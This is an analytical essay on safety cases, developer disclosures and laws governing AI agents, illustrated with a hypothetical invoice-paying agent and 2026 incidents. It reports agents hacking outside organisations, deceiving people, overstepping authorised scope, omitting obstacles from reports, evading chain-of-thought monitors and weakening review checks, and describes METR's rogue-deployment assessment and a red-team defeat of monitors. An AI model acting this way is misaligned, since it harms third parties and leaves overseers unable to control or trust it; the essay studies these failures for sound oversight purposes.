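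For the invoice agent, the register would link the agent's power to pay bills with the risk of a diverted payment, and that risk with a test that uses a fraudulent email. Listed risks that nobody has tested are then easy to find. But the score covers only the risks in the register, so a high score might mean that the list was short. Khan and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical healthcare and trading agents. These examples show how the parts fit together, but not whether the method prevents accidents.

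*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-point workflow, from perception, where the agent takes in information, to audit, to find where existing agent designs include safeguards and where they don't. It covers fields such as power grids and robotics, concludes that they share the same gaps, including too little integration of proofs with live monitoring, and calls for graded certification like aviation's. The workflow has helped organise a survey of research, but certifying an agent would be a much harder test of it.

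One idea they take from vehicle safety would be simple to adopt. Engineers define the conditions a system is designed for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. The invoice agent might be designed for bills in euros, from known suppliers and in languages the company has tested. Any other bill would go to the manager.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) criticises most agent benchmarks for giving generic scores, and proposes certifying agents through simulations based on the rules of a particular industry. One such rule is the $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash transactions. An equivalent test for the invoice agent would include many bills just above and below €1,000. Syed and colleagues propose a six-phase lifecycle with required evidence and a decision at each phase, but acknowledge that nobody has validated it empirically.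 Of the approaches discussed here, only developers' risk reports have been used much on advanced language models, and companies wrote those for a different purpose.

### Confirmation bias and false precision

People who have to argue that their own product is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he warns of bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long known this problem as "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They see a good case as a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Automation could make paper safety easier. *A Structured Approach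 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites several projects in which language models help to write the cases, including one for Baidu's self-driving system.

Numbers can also make a case look stronger than it is. If the company is 95% confident in each of the invoice agent's three subclaims, it can be at least 85% confident that all three are true, since 1 − (3 × 0.05) = 0.85. With 20 subclaims, the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero, and even if the subclaims were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 36%. Many of the inputs are also judgments. For example, nobody can measure the probability that the company has thought of every important threat.

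Anthropic mostly states its confidence in words. Its claims in August ranged from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Together they implied a very low risk, but the company rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty in the argument. This is more honest than a precise figure, though readers may disagree about what "somewhat likely" means. Mowshowitz accepts several of the conclusions but finds some of the arguments for them weak. He also complains that the report concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Someone therefore has to work out how each listed defeater affects the claim.

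Independent review has found errors in a developer's safety argument. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed these errors.

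Even preparing for a review can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found the ones that led them to the fourth incident. But reviewers can check only what they are allowed to see. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked from the August report alone, called their review relatively lightweight.

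Reviewers also need to look for dangers that the company did not list. The August report examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that the company had those eight in mind when it designed its defences, so they are a poor guide to how it would cope with a danger it did not expect. Clymer and others proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases.

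A company can search for defeaters without writing a second case. The invoice agent's maker could give an outside accountant the top claim and a copy of the system, but not the list of risks. The accountant would spend two days trying to make the system lose the company's money before reading the safety case. If a method worked and the case didn't include it, the company's list of risks was incomplete.

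## What companies test and disclose before release

The company building the invoice agent can test its own harness, but its safety case also needs evidence about the model and any agent platform it buys. Developers publish much less about how safe their agents are than about what those agents can do, so a buyer often has to decide without that evidence.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The most detailed count is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. They started with 95 candidate products and kept 30 that were publicly available, could do general work with little supervision, and had either a large audience or a prominent developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demos as of December 31, 2025, but did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave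 substantive comments.

A review of 30 agents found that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Many developers rely on the safety documents of the underlying model, although the same model can behave very differently in another harness.

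The Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only watches. It also has eight safety fields for each agent, including sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents.

| Type of product | Agents | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
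| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

The invoice agent belongs in the last row. It handles small bills at level 5 and large ones at level 4, where the user approves actions. Developers tend to disclose the least about safety for the types of product that need the least supervision. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers of only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

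A blank under "known incidents" may mean that nothing has gone wrong, but this hardly affects the overall result. Eight agents had recorded incidents or security concerns, so at most 22 of the 135 blank safety fields could be blank for this reason. Excluding the "known incidents" field, at least 54% of the safety fields were blank.

### Undisclosed does not mean untested

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The figures of 25 and 23 therefore count cases where they found no public information. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, had an outside firm try to break into its product but published neither the method nor the results. A large customer might be able to get such a report privately, but a small one probably could not.

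The counts also depend on how thoroughly researchers search and how they classify what they find. The University of Cambridge's February 20, 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 blank fields out of 1,350, while the full paper gives 227.

Some developers have since published more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has sections on whether the model respects restrictions and whether it contacts other agents when it should not. It includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester. The card helps companies that use OpenAI's own products, but it is less useful to the invoice agent's maker, which uses its own harness.

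### Tests that delayed or narrowed a release

OpenAI decides on releases partly through its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI (2026) says the framework includes practices that go beyond current law. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely.

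After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a new test modelled on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked software supply chains more often than its predecessors.

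#### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

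This is good evidence that a test of an agent's behaviour can stop a launch. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which shows how much testing can stay hidden. The public cannot know how often a company gets a similar result and releases the model anyway. OpenAI did not abandon the whole generation, and on October 26 it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

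OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. According to the summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, though the fault in GPT-6.2 may have been milder. The two decisions would fit a rule that a new model must not be clearly worse than the last one released. Without the pass mark and both models' scores, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied such a rule.

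Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The system card gives some support to this view. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A newer model could therefore behave worse in use than its predecessor even if their scores are the same.

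Outside testers also had some influence on the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of whether the model would help with biological misuse:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | It delivers preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
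| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |

An early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its separate filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Because OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed, the second result is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters had compensated for a weakness in the model.

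#### Restricting who can use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

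Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its capability, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its tendency to misbehave. Limiting which customers can use a model mainly addresses misuse by people. An agent can still exceed its instructions when a trusted customer or the developer is using it.

### Agents at work inside the companies

Release decisions do not cover the agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined these agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used these models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

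METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its evidence of a motive was that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

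A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic and, playing the role of an AI model, tried to defeat the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that defeating the monitors would be very difficult for the models of the time, which had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

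#### The catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

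In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five of the 44 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR does not present the list as a representative sample. It chose the 18 from its own tests as the most interesting of a larger number, and it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 publicly reported incidents, but this may largely reflect how much it publishes, so a buyer who compared companies by number of incidents would penalise those that disclose more.

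Thirteen of the cases come from the system card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. METR believes most of the publicly reported incidents happened during real use, so some of the model's misbehaviour probably occurred while it was doing ordinary work for Anthropic.

No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied". The catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe ones. Routine monitoring is also sometimes missing, as in OpenAI's July test.

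METR prefers periodic reviews of a whole company to assessments tied to a single model's launch. It also wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access these researchers would need, including the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack included neither kind of access.

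In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs offline and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be much faster than before, but it would not have helped in June, when staff chose to let the test continue.

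### Companies that buy agents

Much less is known about the companies that use agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. They warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The 62% figure also groups companies running small trials with companies whose agents run payments. It does not measure whether a company keeps a list of its agents, limits their credentials or has ever practised stopping one, so it is poor evidence of readiness.

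These companies' control over their agents depends partly on the products they buy. The Index found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others acted autonomously but had no documented stop control, and on some business platforms a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Twelve products had no usage monitoring, or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit. If the invoice agent ran on a platform with a single switch for all agents, a manager worried about one strange payment would have to halt customer service too, and might well wait for more evidence before doing so.

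Some evidence from coding shows what the buyers' own checks have to catch. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for severe cases of two behaviours in two collections of transcripts:

| Collection | Weakened monitoring or review without permission | Oversold its work |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

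The first figure amounts to about 95 sessions in which an agent weakened the checks on its work. The collections differ so much that neither rate can safely be applied to another company.

### Is deployment outpacing practice?

Staufer argues that agents are spreading faster than developers evaluate their safety, and that the gap is widening. The Index supports the first claim fairly well, but only in terms of what developers disclose. Of its 30 agents, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025, and most had no public safety results. A single snapshot cannot show that the gap is widening, and blank fields cannot show how much testing happened in private. The events of summer 2026 are stronger evidence about practice because they revealed failures at organisations with unusually large safety teams. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports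 that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If organisations adopt technology slowly, not every new ability is likely to lead immediately to agents with power over money or live systems. The researchers still call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

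If organisations do change slowly, they will probably also be slow to introduce access rules, agent inventories and stop drills. Connecting an agent to a mailbox may take an afternoon, while agreeing on who may shut it down can take months. Slow adoption helps only if companies use the extra time to prepare these measures, and the McKinsey figure does not show whether they do.

The other reply is that released products carry more safeguards than the models in the summer's tests. SecureBio's results and OpenAI's experiments with its product harnesses both support this, so the rates from those tests are not forecasts of what ordinary customers will see. But these safeguards mostly target hacking and biological misuse, and the Index found no documented guardrails for nine of its 30 products. Customers can also remove protections, as many Claude Code users have done by switching off permission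 checks.

The evidence shows that leading developers now sometimes delay or restrict a model because of test results, but that their control of agents in testing and internal use lagged behind the agents' abilities in 2026. There is too little evidence to draw a general conclusion about the companies that buy agents. Even if these companies adopt agents slowly on average, that would do little to protect a company that gives an agent too much access, as PocketOS did.

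## What laws and official guidance require

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves what to test and publish, but laws now limit that freedom, most of all in the European Union. The main laws regulate AI models or particular uses of AI, so they apply to an agent only through the model it uses or the task it performs. Some official guidance covers agents directly, but it is voluntary.

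| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach agents? | Does it reach internal testing? | Due before or at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes | Through the model | Disputed | Documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluations and risk reduction |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 | If the agent does a listed job | Mostly not | Some users must first assess the effects on people's rights |
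| EU Code of Practice | No, but it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Through the model | It covers a model's whole life | A report to the regulator |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Through the model | It covers risks from internal use | Disclosures when the developer deploys a model |
| Singapore's ten principles | No | Written for agents | They include testing before deployment | Nothing compulsory |

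### The EU's rules for models and for agents

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

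Makers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses systemic risk, its maker must also evaluate it, including by attacking it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, which can be well before release. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions agents among the uses of these models and loss of control among the risks that makers must address.

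No official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Developers who follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model reaches the EU market. They can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if they supply an interim version and the office considers them to be acting in good faith. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

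The invoice agent's maker has much lighter duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The agent's maker is entitled to documentation of the model's intended tasks and technical requirements, and can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. This documentation describes the model, so the maker still has to test its own harness. Since August 2, 2026, interactive AI systems must also tell people that they are not dealing with a human, a rule that would probably apply to the agent's emails to suppliers. National authorities enforce this rule unless the same company provides both the model and the system, in which case the AI Office does.

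The EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Commission, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would be a typical high-risk system. One that pays suppliers' bills probably wouldn't be high-risk, even though it could lose its owner a great deal of money.

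### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, when its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models became mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The headline also suggests that few people were available to check the most advanced models.

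The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang Ying (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, published in the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, but the European Commission has not published a list. On October 9, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission.

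Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk's newsletter describes further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

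On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of December 6, it had announced no formal proceedings. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

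### Does the research exemption cover the summer's tests?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests. Zhang adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. On that reading, a developer could avoid the duties by never releasing a model, however dangerous its agents were inside the company.

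The most detailed argument for wider coverage is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues as follows:

1. A developer builds a model into an agent and lets its own staff use it.
2. This puts an AI system into service, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union".
3. A recital (one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles) treats a model as being on the market once its maker has built it into a system and put that system into service.
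4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

Each of the middle steps is open to challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the second step requires some use in the EU. The recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the recital itself contains an exception for purely internal processes. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that internal use is generally outside the Act unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. The Commission's guidelines include the same two conditions.

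A separate exemption covers models and systems made and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions, normally with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would qualify, but work to improve a commercial model would not. It is also hard to call a hacking test controlled if its agents reach other companies' servers. Pistillo concedes, however, that some scientific projects are vast, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that research often serves both science and product development.

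Even on his reading, the Act doesn't cover testing done before a model is deployed, internally or publicly. This exclusion could apply to the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI had used it only in training and tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that this internal model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

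The Commission may have an easier case over models that were already on sale. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), another law firm's guide, says the Commission counts a model's life from its main training run through all later development and use. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest of the agents in that attack. If it was on the EU market by July, OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce its risks, and that duty could cover a test with its filters off. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

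Timing could also matter, because although the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, all the summer's incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, the exemption looks like a serious defence for a model that was only tested, and a much weaker one for a product.

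### Who has to hear about an incident, and when

The Act has two reporting duties. One covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, while the other requires makers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. The Act tells model makers to report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns this into deadlines:

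| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | Within 15 days |

The time limit for the first report starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report must cover the harm, the model and the chain of events. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days after the incident ends.

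These dates apply the five-day limit to events in the summer of 2026. They assume that each event counted as a serious breach, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Event | When the time might start | Five days later | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control OpenAI's package server | July 5, when staff were dealing with it | July 10 | After the attack on Hugging Face |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 20, when the two companies made the connection | July 25 | July 21 |
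| Claude models attack three organisations | July 23, when Anthropic found signs of internet access | July 28 | July 30 |
| Agents attack outsiders in the UK institute's test | July 28, if the developers learned of it that day | August 2 | August 4 |

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident well within five days, but a public statement does not replace a report to the AI Office, which has a secure channel for such reports, according to the European Commission. Anthropic published two days after the limit in the table, but signs of internet access are not yet evidence of an attack, so its deadline may well have been later. Either company may also have reported privately.

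In the first row, a report would have been due on July 10, the day before agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. To describe the chain of events, somebody at OpenAI would have had to ask how the agents had cooperated. That person might then have learned about the notes that another team had seen in May, though that might not have changed the outcome.

These deadlines depend on a company noticing what its agents do. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so the five days would have started about seven months late. The Code partly addresses this by committing developers to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and to make it easy for others to report them. These steps would not reveal an attack that nobody outside the company had noticed. The deadlines also cover only reports to authorities, not to victims, who may have to rely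 on other laws or their own security staff.

The UK institute was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so under the Code those companies would have been responsible for making any report. The institute briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also cut off all its users' access to the models. Its public report a week later was more detailed than either company's first statements about its own incidents.

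### American states, Congress and NIST

California's Senate Bill 53 deals with internal use more directly than the EU's AI Act does. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, as Pistillo notes. This duty applies whether or not a model kept inside the company counts as "on the market". However, it covers only catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully even if its agents made smaller errors, such as paying the wrong bills.

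Zhang describes how state laws are starting to cover training. California counts the computing power used to retrain a model towards the threshold at which its law applies, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act names development as well as deployment. The main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. Between them, the two laws supervise earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. A yearly audit could find that a company had no rule for stopping a test, but it would happen far too late for anyone to intervene in the test itself.

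Members of Congress cited the Hugging Face attack in a July bill on shutting down AI models, but the bill creates no duties unless it becomes law. November's elections may affect what Congress does next. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Uuk's newsletter, Democrats won both chambers, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and the EU hopes this will make a global agreement easier.

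The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST, helped analyse the 2026 contest in which people tried to hijack agents. It also receives data from the contest, including the attack strategies, and plans to use it to improve later tests. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, and tricked some into sending fraudulent emails or running malicious software. Such measurements can help a buyer choose a model, but a poor result does not keep a product off the market.

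### Singapore's ten principles for agents

The most complete official list of practices for agents comes from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presented the result in July. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office and the UK institute, as well as Summer Yue, whose agent had deleted her emails in February. A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles. The last column gives a possible application of each to the invoice agent.

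| Stage | Principle | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | A bank token that works only for approved accounts |
| | Traceable identity | Its own login, so the bank can tell its payments from the manager's |
| | Auditability | A record of every tool call that the agent cannot edit |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Tests in the harness the company will really use |
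| | Adversarial resilience | Repeated attacks with fraudulent emails |
| | Multi-agent stability | A check that a hijacked purchasing agent cannot direct its payments |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | A payment checker that enforces the approval rule |
| | Interruptibility | A stop that also cancels payments waiting to go out |
| | Legibility | Reports that the manager can follow |
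| | Human oversight | The manager's approval for any new account |

The list closely matches the evidence from the summer. OpenAI's agents shared a login, for example, and Anthropic's harness ignored an agent's attempts to quit. But a company could claim to follow all ten principles and still carry out each one badly, because a principle such as "human oversight" does not specify how often a person must catch a dangerous action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the practices vary in maturity, and that those for groups of agents and for agents' supply chains still need research. They also spread responsibility among developers, the companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. This is realistic, since the tool maker, the user and the cloud provider all contributed to the PocketOS deletion, but each party can then more easily leave a safeguard to somebody else.

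The report describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document. But its contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods.

EU financial regulators have urged firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage hacking risks from advanced AI, Pinsent Masons reports. Zhang advises Chinese developers to monitor chains of thought, isolate test networks in two layers and report security incidents during training, all before the law requires it. She expects regulators to create a "quasi-provider" category for companies whose models are still in training or testing.

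### Is there a regulatory gap?

Some see a gap in the rules for the period before release. Developers can test agents with filters off and limits removed, yet the duties imposed by EU law are least certain at this stage, and those imposed by US state laws are least direct. Zhang argues that EU lawmakers had a finished product in mind, and that companies cannot hold themselves to account through internal reviews.

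The opposing view is that ordinary law already covers the harm, so lawmakers do not need a special rule for each new tool. Breaking into someone's computers is a crime in most countries, victims can sue a careless company for the damage it causes, and contracts and product law settle many disputes between buyers and suppliers. Ordinary law works fairly well for accidents like the PocketOS deletion, where the victim knew at once what it had lost and had contracts with the companies involved. If the invoice agent sends €900 to a fraudster, its owner can try to recover the money from the agent's maker or the bank, although the contract may leave the owner to bear the loss.

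Computer-crime laws are hard to apply to the summer's attacks. Zhang points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But these laws usually require that somebody knew about or intended the break-in. A model cannot stand trial, and OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would fit better, and the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would be strong evidence for it. Hugging Face, however, did not publicly pursue OpenAI and worked with it on the repairs. That may have been best for both companies, but it meant no court examined whether the test had been reasonably safe.

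Lawsuits also require a victim who knows about the harm and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The UK institute found no resulting harm in its case, so a maintainer whom an agent had pressured with fake identities would probably have little to claim. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to test carefully, but it does not oblige anyone to check a sandbox beforehand or tell a regulator when agents escape.

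Existing law therefore leaves a partial gap, mainly missing or uncertain duties to make internal tests safe and to report what goes wrong in them. The Commission's planned investigations could show how much of this gap the AI Act already fills. If the courts read the research exemption broadly, a developer's duties under the Act would be weakest when it runs its most capable agents with their safeguards switched off.
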